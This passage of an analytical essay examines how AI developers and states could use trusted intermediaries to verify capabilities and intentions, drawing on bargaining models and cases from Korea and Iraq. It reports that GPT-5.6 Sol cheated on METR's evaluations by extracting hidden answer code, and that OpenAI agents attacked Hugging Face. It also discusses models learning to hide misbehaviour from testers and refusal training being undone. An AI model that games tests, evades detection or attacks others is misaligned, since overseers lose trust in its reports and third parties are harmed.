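Strong states sometimes hide too. In late November 1950, American commanders in Korea thought they faced about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country on mountain roads, with orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. General MacArthur launched an offensive meant to get his troops home by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

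Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China hid its army from the Americans when revealing it might have stopped their advance. Surprise is useful only once a war has begun, and he thinks it highly doubtful that China preferred a war to successful deterrence. Some historians disagree and believe China wanted to fight, which would explain why it hid its army.

His explanation is that a strong side wants its opponent to think it strong during the negotiations but weak if they fail. Suppose a strong country would win 90 percent of the time against an unprepared opponent and 70 percent against one that has mobilised, and war costs it 0.05. In one stable outcome of his model, with other numbers chosen to match, it has two sensible demands:

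- It can ask for 0.9, which reveals its strength. The opponent refuses 80 percent of the time and mobilises, so the demand is worth 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.7.
- It can ask for 0.6, as a weak country would. The opponent refuses 40 percent of the time but doesn't mobilise, so this demand is worth 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The strong country therefore sometimes asks for less than it would get from fighting a fully prepared opponent, hoping the opponent will refuse and be caught unprepared. A bigger advantage from surprise makes this trick less common in the model, because a cautious opponent mobilises on weaker evidence.

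A trusted verifier would help the strong country here. If the country could prove its strength without risking war, its opponent would concede the full 0.9 to avoid the costs of mobilising and fighting. The model therefore explains why a strong side hides when it can show strength only by making risky demands, but it doesn't show that such a side would refuse an AI intermediary. China hid its troops partly because they would have been easy targets for American aircraft if exposed. A verifier could have avoided that danger only if its verdict kept the troops' location secret.

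In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study this choice in long peacetime rivalries. Revealing a secret capability may impress an adversary, but it also helps the adversary prepare a defence. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it and the adversary may not be able to counter it. Revealing a flaw in an adversary's software is a poor choice because the adversary will fix it. But the owner of an AI system that finds such flaws can reveal one, let the adversary fix it, and still use the system to look for others.

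### Iraq and Israel

Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade, and he seems to have cultivated doubt in both periods. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study by Woods, Lacey and Williamson which found that Saddam told his inner circle the weapons were gone. When someone suggested publicly removing all doubt, he "flatly rejected" the idea because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack.

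Iran was probably the enemy Saddam Hussein had most in mind. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons of mass destruction after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded in 2004 that Iran was the main reason for his policy on such weapons, and that Israel and his standing in the Arab world were secondary reasons.

*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. Suppose Iran would attack Iraq if it thought the chance that Iraq had weapons was below 30 percent, and the United States would attack if it thought the chance was above 60 percent. Any shared estimate between those figures keeps both from attacking, while proof in either direction leads one of them to attack. But if Iran's threshold were 50 percent and America's 40, at least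 one of them would attack whatever their shared estimate was.

Iraq readmitted UN inspectors in November 2002 and declared that it had no weapons of mass destruction. American leaders didn't believe it after its years of evasion. A state that has cultivated doubt for a decade can't easily remove it in a few months, and a credible intermediary would have been most useful to Iraq then. But an intermediary would have made no difference if American leaders were hawks in Baliga and Sjöström's sense, who attack whatever the inspectors find. We also don't know whether Iraq's ambiguity had deterred Iran, which might not have attacked anyway.

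Israel's policy is harder to explain as a way to keep rivals guessing. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), an account of a seminar at Columbia, calls it particularly puzzling because most people already believe Israel has strategic weapons. Deterrence theory would suggest advertising them. Baliga and Sjöström quote one explanation, that open acknowledgement could invite sanctions or start an arms race in the Middle East. They also report that before North Korea's first nuclear test, a North Korean vice minister told visiting American scientists that confirming its weapons might cause the United States to act.

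Other governments are uncertain mainly about the size and quality of Israel's nuclear arsenal. Israel's official silence lets them avoid responding publicly to an arsenal they privately believe exists. They would learn little from a confidential verdict that Israel had nuclear weapons, but a public one could force them to act.

### Models that outsiders can't examine

AI developers keep some of their best models unreleased. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the system that produced it, so results like these can show a rival the least that the model can do without revealing how the developer trained it. The rival still has to guess how many attempts failed, how much the answers cost, and what the model can do outside mathematics.

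Such results also affect what a rival believes about other developers. If the rival learns that one developer's unreleased model is far better than its public ones, it may suspect that others have something similar. A developer with no better unreleased model benefits from that suspicion as long as it stays silent, like the weak rival in the example at 80 percent.

A company may keep a model unreleased to protect its methods from competitors or because it thinks the model is dangerous, rather than for strategic ambiguity. Developers sometimes offer a risky capability, such as finding flaws in software, to a small group of vetted users first. This may leave a foreign government guessing even if the developer never intended it. Developers do tend to behave somewhat differently depending on their motives.

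| Motive for secrecy | What the developer would hide | What would make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a rival guessing | How capable its best model is, or whether it exists | A rival that starts to underestimate or overestimate it dangerously |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods, data and costs | Competitors that have found the same methods |
| Caution | Details that would help someone misuse the model | Better safeguards |

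Offering a developer an intermediary that would reveal only a verdict on its model's capability would help show why the developer is secretive. A company that only wants to protect its methods has little to lose from the verdict, and a cautious one may want governments to know about the danger. A developer that wants to keep a rival guessing would refuse even if it was certain that nothing else would leak. Refusal alone isn't conclusive, because the developer may distrust the intermediary or expect a high score to attract regulation. Internal documents would be better evidence, and so would the timing, if a developer became more secretive before diplomatic talks rather than before a product launch or after a worrying safety test.

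These motives can also coexist. A developer that withheld a model out of caution may later find that a rival's uncertainty is useful and keep the model hidden longer than safety requires.

### A verdict that preserves some doubt

An intermediary doesn't have to report everything it finds. In the earlier example, where the rival can secretly become strong at a cost of 0.1, the two sides could program the intermediary never to describe a strong rival as weak. When it finds a weak rival, it would report this only a quarter of the time, at random, and otherwise report "no finding".

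If the proposer makes the safe offer after "no finding", a rival that stays unarmed then expects 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as it would get from arming. In the stable outcome, the rival arms 60 percent of the time, and the intermediary reports "no finding" in 90 percent of cases. The rival is armed in two thirds of those cases, which is just enough to make the safe offer worthwhile.

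| | No verifier | Full proof | Partial verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival arms | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of conflict | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposer's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rival's expected payoff, after the cost of arming | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The partial verdict prevents conflict as well as full proof does. It also leads to less arming, because an unarmed rival can usually still pass for a strong one.

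The same device can help when the rival's strength is already fixed, with even odds that the rival is strong or weak. If the intermediary reported weakness only 60 percent of the time, there would be no conflict, the proposer's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.52, and the rival's would rise from 0.4 to 0.48. The remaining doubt gives the rival its share of the gain, so the rival doesn't have to rely on a promise from the proposer.

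This only works if the parties limit the number of inspections. With a fresh random draw each time, four inspections would expose a weak rival about two thirds of the time. The two sides also have to agree on the reporting rate, and the best rate depends on the costs of arming and of conflict, which they may dispute. Politicians on the proposer's side might struggle to defend an inspector that deliberately conceals some of its findings.

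Even a verdict about something other than strength can remove useful doubt. In the example where the rival has an 80 percent chance of being strong, suppose the intermediary reports only whether the rival is complying with a limit on training runs. If every weak rival complies but only a quarter of strong ones do, a verdict of "below the agreed limit" lowers the chance that the rival is strong to 50 percent. The proposer then makes the low offer, which the strong rivals that complied will refuse. Conflict occurs in 20 percent of all cases, up from none before the inspection. If three quarters of strong rivals complied, the chance after the same verdict would be 75 percent, and the proposer would still make the safe offer.

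## What if developers do not know what their own systems can do?

The examples so far have assumed that each side knows its own strength, which is more plausible for an army than for a new AI model. If a developer doesn't know what its model can do, it has no secret about this to keep from a rival, and an intermediary could read all its files without finding one to confirm.

Developers' ignorance of what their own systems can do isn't always bad for peace. In the earlier bargaining example, only the rival knew whether it would win 70 or 30 percent of the time, so the proposer gambled on a low offer and half the cases ended in conflict. If neither side knows, the rival expects to win half the time. Conflict still costs each side 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the rival. The proposer offers 0.4, and the rival accepts without a conflict.

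Bargaining can fail when neither side knows what the systems can do and the two disagree about their chances of winning. If each thinks it would win 70 percent of the time, each wants at least 0.6, and no split gives both that much. A deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1 plus the combined costs of conflict. Here that limit is 1.2, so two sides that each expected to win 60 percent of the time could only just settle.

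Shared ignorance may not last, because either side can gain by secretly ending it. If the rival secretly tests its model, it can accept the offer of 0.4 if it learns it is weak, or refuse and get 0.6 from conflict if it learns it is strong. This raises its average payoff from 0.4 to 0.5. If the proposer is sure the rival has done this, it goes back to offering 0.2, and half the cases end in conflict again.

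### Can two rational rivals both expect to win?

Political scientists have long blamed wars on mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that this explanation fails if both sides are rational. It illustrates the argument with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins a point from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

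Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play. But Bob will reason the same way and play only with a 4 or higher, so the best she can get with a 4 is a tie. She should therefore wait for a 5. Bob will too, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only 6 against 6, where both would pay the fee for a certain tie, so neither ever plays.

The general result covers disputes in which either side can choose a settlement instead of fighting, both know when a war is about to happen, and both held the same beliefs before receiving any private information. Averaged over all the situations in which the two would fight, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under a settlement. For both to prefer war, each side's average chance of winning would have to be at least its average share plus its costs. Adding these two conditions together would require 1 to be at least as large as 1 plus both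 sides' costs, which is impossible. The result holds even for some leaders who reason badly, such as those who ignore unwelcome news.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object that this setup lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They return to the single-offer model and show that war occurs there exactly when both sides are optimistic. This requires that the proposer think the chance of facing a strong rival is fairly low (below two thirds, in the example above) and that the rival actually be strong.

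Fey and Ramsay objected that in such models the proposer learns from a refusal that its rival is strong, but the game ends before it can improve its offer. Slantchev and Tarar therefore tried a version in which the proposer can always reopen talks. In that version, a proposer that is happy with the status quo never concedes anything, because the rival can't fight without the proposer's consent. They add that if the rival could be weak, moderate or strong, a refusal may rule out only the weak type, so the proposer can still be optimistic when war begins.

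In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) replied that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Slantchev and Tarar count any rival that knows it is strong as optimistic.

The model in which either side can start a conflict seems to fit AI better. A developer needs nobody's permission to race, and its rival can't stop it by continuing to negotiate. The dice game still shows that a side whose rival turns down a fair offer should ask what the rival knows. But Alice can learn something from Bob's willingness to play only because he has looked at his die. A developer that hasn't properly tested its model may refuse an offer merely because it is confident, in which case its rival can learn little from the refusal about the developer's strength.

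### Learning the same fact and disagreeing more

Rivals may also disagree from the start. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, defended their earlier model, in which two nations begin with different beliefs about which would eventually win. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, had criticised that model, arguing that if the beliefs differ because of education, culture or experience, those are private information, which the usual models can handle. If the beliefs differ for no such reason, they argued, the theory explains little more than a claim that nations fight because they like to.

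Their comment also shows how evidence can lead rational rivals to disagree. In a slightly adapted version of their example, there are six equally likely situations. B would win a race in situations 1 and 2, and A would win in the rest. The true situation is 2. A has narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and B has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so they agree that B has a one in three chance of winning.

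Now an inspector proves to both that the situation isn't 3. A had already ruled that out, so it still gives itself a two in three chance. B is left with 2 and 5, so its estimate of its own chance rises to one half. If conflict lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, A will accept no less than 0.62 and B no less than 0.45, and these add up to more than 1. A true and trusted report has therefore eliminated every deal that both would accept on these estimates. An intermediary that combined everything the two sides knew would have found that only 2 and 5 were possible, and could have told both that their chances were even.

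### Why untested models make silence ambiguous

Uncertainty also weakens unraveling, because silence no longer has to mean bad news. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In his model, some managers have no forecast to release, and investors can't tell them apart from managers with bad news.

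Take the developers from the earlier example, whose capability is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. Suppose each has a one-half chance of having no test result to show, whatever its true level. Developers that know they are at 60 or 80 still publish. The silent group then consists of the untested developers, whose average is 50, and those that know they are at 20 or 40. The average for the whole group is

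(0.5 × 50 + 0.125 × 20 + 0.125 × 40) ÷ 0.75 = 43.3

so a developer at 40 does better by staying silent.

| Developer | Rival can't tell who has a result | Intermediary confirms who has a result |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it is at 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Knows it is at 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Knows it is at 40 | 43.3 (silent) | 40 |
| Knows it is at 20 | 43.3 (silent) | 20 |
| Has no result | 43.3 (silent) | 50 |

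An intermediary could help here without reporting any scores. If it confirmed which developers had no result, the others could no longer explain their silence by claiming to have none. The untested developers would gain from this, so they should be willing to cooperate. Even incomplete confirmation can help, because a developer with a score of 40 discloses once the chance of having no result falls below one third. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found a similar effect in a model where investors bid for a company. The company withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has information. Proving that a developer has no result is difficult, though, because an engineer may have tried the model informally and kept no record.

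### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A government might try to solve the problem by requiring developers to publish every result, but this can discourage testing. Suppose a test costs 5, in the same units. A developer that tests and publishes gets 50 on average, minus the cost of the test, which leaves 45. A developer that doesn't test gets 50, because the law forbids hiding results and the rival therefore believes that a silent developer has none. As a result, no developer tests. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) identified this effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, a study of sellers who decide whether to test their products.

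Without the law, developers would test. If none of them did, the rival would assume a silent developer's system was a 50. A developer could then test in private, publish a 60 or 80, and hide a 20 or 40, which would earn it (80 + 60 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 − 5 = 55 on average. But once the rival expects developers to test, it no longer takes silence to mean that a developer doesn't know its result, and unraveling leads developers to publish. In this example, the law therefore reduces the information developers reveal, although it was meant to increase it.

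The developers end up with only 45 each on average because they paid for tests that tell them apart but don't improve their systems. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argued that sellers who are free to hide bad results have too much reason to look for good ones. An AI test may be worth more, since a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can fix it. An agreement could therefore require developers to run the test at a fixed point in development and have the intermediary confirm that they did.

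### How well do developers know their own models?

Recent measurements suggest that developers often don't know very well what their systems can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model frequently cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how the testers scored the cheating.

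| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust, though other evidence led it to believe the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take that long. The same test results could therefore put OpenAI slightly behind Anthropic or far ahead of it. Two governments could each cite the figure that favoured its own side without lying.

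A model's scores also depend on the software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments, with the foundation's standard setup. It scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard setup is better for comparing models, but a rival worried about what OpenAI could do would care more about the higher score.

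Developers are sometimes unsure about dangerous abilities too. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI decided on 1 September that it had. The company can also be slow to learn what its systems have done. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

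More access doesn't always produce a clear answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that published estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 within about six weeks.

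Later measurements haven't settled the matter. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The update covered more open-ended work, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. On GDPx, a set of long professional tasks that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published the same month, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12 percent. GPT-6 Astra came third, but Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that it comes first without the three fields in which safety filters interfered.

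Observers with much the same evidence also disagree about what it means. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents could complete 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data from OpenAI and Google as proof that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI self-improvement less than a year away. An intermediary could confirm every score without resolving this disagreement, which is about how far success on tidy tests carries over to messier work. Two governments could disagree in the same way, whether or not one calls that a difference in prior beliefs.

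### What an intermediary can still certify

An intermediary could confirm how much computing power went into a model, whether the developer ran the agreed tests on its best model, how many attempts it allowed, and whether it stopped training when the agreement required, all without knowing how capable the model is. Outside testers usually establish less than this. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten business days of remote access, used five tasks, and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

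If the agreement limits capability, it has to specify how to score cheating. Under a ceiling of 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if cheating counted as failure, since the top of that interval is 40 hours, but it would exceed the limit if cheating counted as success. If the cheating attempts were left out, the interval would run from 13 hours to more than a year, and the result would be unclear. Negotiators would have to decide beforehand how to handle an unclear result.

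The growth rate of AI capability may be easier to certify than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours might be anywhere from 7 to 37. A limit on how fast capability grows would therefore depend less on measuring its level accurately, although ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would also affect the trend.

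OpenAI has suggested another measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular uses. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company published its own record in November 2026, called on others to do the same and proposed using the figures to pace development. An intermediary could run two rivals' models on the same hidden text and report only whether their perplexities differed by more than an agreed amount. Perplexity wouldn't measure how much each developer later gained from further training or better tools.

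Test results may also become less informative if models learn to recognise tests. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR says it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an outsider would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour. An AI intermediary could have that access, but it would still be looking for something the developer had missed.

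### Would joint testing calm rivals or reveal a lead?

Rivals could have the intermediary test both sides' models together and report the same result to each side. How they respond would depend on what they believed beforehand.

If both sides shared the same uncertainty, a test would gain them nothing on average. In the example at the start, the proposer expects 0.6 and the rival 0.4 without a test. If a public test shows which type the rival is, the proposer gets 0.4 or 0.8 and the rival gets 0.6 or 0.2, which average out to the same amounts. A government that dislikes risk would rather sign before the test. But suppose the two had signed an even split, and a later test showed that one of them would win a race 70 percent of the time. That side could expect 0.6 from racing, more than the 0.5 it gets from the deal, so it would want to reopen it. If the test showed a 60 percent chance or less,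 neither side would gain by racing.

Rivals that each expect to win 70 percent of the time have no deal for a test to upset. A test result that both accept would give them a common estimate of their chances and make a range of deals possible again, even if the estimate was wrong. Each also expects the test to show that it is ahead, so both have a reason to agree to the test.

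## Can an inspector verify resolve and intentions?

A joint test can show two rivals how well each would do in a race, but not how much damage either would accept to win (resolve) or what the winner would do afterwards (intentions). Inspectors can't find resolve or intentions in a data centre because they are dispositions of leaders, who can change their minds or lose office.

Suppose a government expects a race to cost it $100 billion and has an even chance of winning. If it thinks winning is worth $1 trillion, its cost in the bargaining model is 0.1, and it will accept no less than a share of 0.4. If it thinks winning is worth only $500 billion, its cost is 0.2, and it will accept 0.3. An inspector could check the $100 billion estimate but not how much the leaders value winning.

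Hidden resolve is less of an obstacle to peace than hidden strength, because if both sides know the odds of victory, they should prefer a split that matches those odds to war, however resolved they are. An intermediary that confirmed both sides' capabilities could make such a split possible without learning anything about resolve. Confirming capabilities doesn't solve the problem of hidden intentions, because a fair share today is worth little to a government that expects its rival to take it back later.

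### Signals, indices and costs

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a state can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices, which are hard to fake. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* says indices require too much sacrifice, or are too integral to an actor's makeup, to be mere talk. A promise never to attack is a signal. A large stock of AI chips, which an inspector can count, is an index of capability. Indices of intentions are scarcer and more ambiguous. For example, a state that trains AI systems to find flaws in software may want to repair its own networks or break into its rival's.

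Signals are more convincing when they are costly to send. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a promise that the public would be angry to see broken. They sink costs when they do something that is costly at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic against bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

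Suppose a resolved government would gain 12 by convincing its rival that it is resolved, and an unresolved government would gain 5 by doing the same. If mobilising troops costs 8, only the resolved government will do it, so mobilisation proves resolve. But if the unresolved government would gain 9, it will mobilise too. An inspector can confirm in both cases that the government spent 8. But the spending proves resolve only if an unresolved government would have gained less than 8, and the inspector can't measure that gain.

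Mobilisation costs money, but it also makes an army more likely to win, which changes a government's reasons to fight. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* models both effects and finds that bluffing is then possible.

The evidence on costly signals is mixed. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, in which tying hands and sinking costs both affected judgements of resolve. But Gleditsch describes a book by Dan Reiter that finds essentially no historical cases of successful coercion through brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a risk that a crisis will get out of control.

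Words may also carry more information than Fearon's earlier work on cheap talk implied. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threat can damage relations on other issues. A government that cares little about the dispute may not want to take that risk, so a rival can learn something even from a purely verbal threat.

Agreeing to an inspection could also be a signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that institutions can serve as costly signals as well as commitments. A government that plans to cheat has more to fear from inspectors, so agreeing to admit them would be some evidence that a government doesn't plan to cheat. But consent is weak evidence if the government expects to become strong enough to throw the inspectors out.

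### Can a state prove that it will show restraint?

Most theories of signalling explain how a state can make a threat believable, but Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. An adversary that wasn't convinced might launch a preventive war before the United States gained that ability.

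They consider four kinds of costly signal, following Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, who added two to Fearon's list.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | What an inspector could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other states' sovereignty | The promise and any formal penalty |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base abroad | The spending |
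| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | The continuing payments |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Computer chips in a third party's custody | The number of chips and who controls them |

In Quek's experiments, the first three kinds improved credibility only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Patell and Guest find that the kinds also differ in theory. In their model, one state will gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack before that happens. Only the first state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive.

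Suppose each side loses 10 if the rival attacks. If the state later uses its advantage against the rival, the rival loses 40. An aggressive state gains 30 by doing this, and a restrained one gains nothing. A restrained state would give up as much as 10 to avoid the attack, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 40, because it also wants to keep its chance of gaining 30. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive state would therefore also deter a restrained one. Splitting the cost into instalments doesn't help, because the state owes them however it behaves.

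Tied hands can work if the state would lose at least 30 by breaking its promise. An aggressive state then has nothing to gain from using its advantage, so both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. The rival never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to. A deposit of 30 that the state forfeits by breaking its word has the same effect. Inspectors are more useful here because they can confirm that the penalty is real, but they can't confirm that it is large enough, since that depends on how much an aggressive government would value dominance.

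Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they might have little power to do that once one state dominated the rest.

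### What if the leaders change?

The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a state's type can change. Signalling models usually assume that it stays fixed, but an election can replace restrained leaders with aggressive ones, and power may change the people who hold it. *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar objection about China, that even if Beijing's goals haven't changed, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities.

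Patell and Guest suppose that the rival is sure the state is restrained today but sees a probability p that it will become aggressive before it gains the advantage. If V is the rival's loss when the state uses that advantage and c is the cost of a preventive conflict, the rival holds back only if

p × V ≤ c, or p ≤ c ÷ V

With the numbers above, the limit is 10 ÷ 40 = 25 percent. If the rival thinks a change is more likely than that, it attacks even though it believes the signal.

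The result also assumes that dominance could become worth more to the state than the penalty, as might happen if a new leader cared less about the country's reputation. Without such a change, a penalty of 30 in the basic model would restrain the state whenever it became aggressive.

The formula also shows that proof of present intentions can prevent an attack only if the state is unlikely enough to change later. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the state is restrained now, and a 20 percent chance that a restrained state will change. The chance that the state stays restrained is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent, which leaves a 28 percent danger, so the rival attacks. Proof that the state is restrained today would reduce the danger to 20 percent, and the rival would hold back. But if the chance of a change were 30 percent, even perfect proof about today wouldn't prevent the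 attack.

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals are meant to make a change in intentions less likely or easier to notice. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and regular diplomacy could give adversaries fresh evidence of its aims. Congress could demand earlier notice of covert action and more say over first strikes. Such laws would need careful wording. An unsuccessful 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a fast attack by AI-derived weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for secret weapons programmes could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were close.

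### Removing the option

A state could instead make the feared action impossible, so that its leaders' intentions no longer mattered. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version would ensure that the state's AI systems lack the abilities the action requires, such as the ability to design radically new weapons. Another would leave those abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them for that action, even when their operators ask.

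Suppose the rival from the earlier example thinks aggressive leaders have a 40 percent chance of taking power and would need AI to use their advantage. An intermediary tests the state's AI systems with thousands of requests to cripple the rival's power grid or overthrow its government. The systems refuse every time. If nobody could change the systems, the rival would have nothing to fear from those leaders.

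But the state can retrain the systems the next day. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. If the rival thinks aggressive leaders would succeed in secretly retraining or replacing the systems 70 percent of the time, the danger is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent, and the rival attacks. If repeated checks cut the leaders' chance of success to 60 percent, the danger falls to 24 percent and the rival holds back. A guarantee that leaders might evade can still prevent a war if it is hard enough to undo.

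The intermediary could compare each running system with the version it tested, but it would have to test every legitimate upgrade and could miss a retrained copy on undeclared computers. A system that refuses to attack anyone might still help train a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to help only with successors that carry the same guarantee, but nobody knows how to make a rule last through many generations. A system could also help invent a technology that the military could later use without AI.

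They go on to describe three more speculative ways to constrain a state:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. It would have to act quickly, because an aggressive United States might take them back by force.
- **Active shields.** These weapons would fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to trick them about who attacked first. A simpler lock that stopped a weapon from entering a rival's territory would only need to know where the weapon was.
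- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed UN sanctions to return automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

An inspector could check much of this equipment more easily than a leader's intentions. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they aren't sure it should.

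### Why an uncertain rival needs less reassurance

Patell and Guest's models assume that the state will gain a decisive advantage. They also argue in their main text, without modeling it, that restraint is easier to demonstrate when the adversary doubts that the state will gain this advantage.

The same numbers show roughly how much doubt about US intentions could matter. Suppose the rival sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it, for a combined chance of 30 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would then use the advantage against it, it would attack, because its expected loss from holding back (0.3 × 40 = 12) would exceed the loss of 10 from attacking. But it would hold back if it thought the chance of such use was below 83 percent. A rival that was sure the United States would gain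 the advantage would hold back only if it put that chance at 25 percent or less.

Several weak measures might together bring the figure below 83 percent, which is why Patell and Guest recommend layering them. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. But an intermediary that proved the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage would lower the limit back to 25 percent. Proof of capability can therefore make it harder to reassure a rival enough about intentions.

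### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that great powers can't reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions. Neither a state's political system nor its behaviour is a reliable guide, because peaceful and aggressive states may have reasons to act alike. Evidence about what a state will want in ten years is even weaker. According to *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on his article, this uncertainty makes states strengthen their forces, which can lead to arms races and perhaps war.

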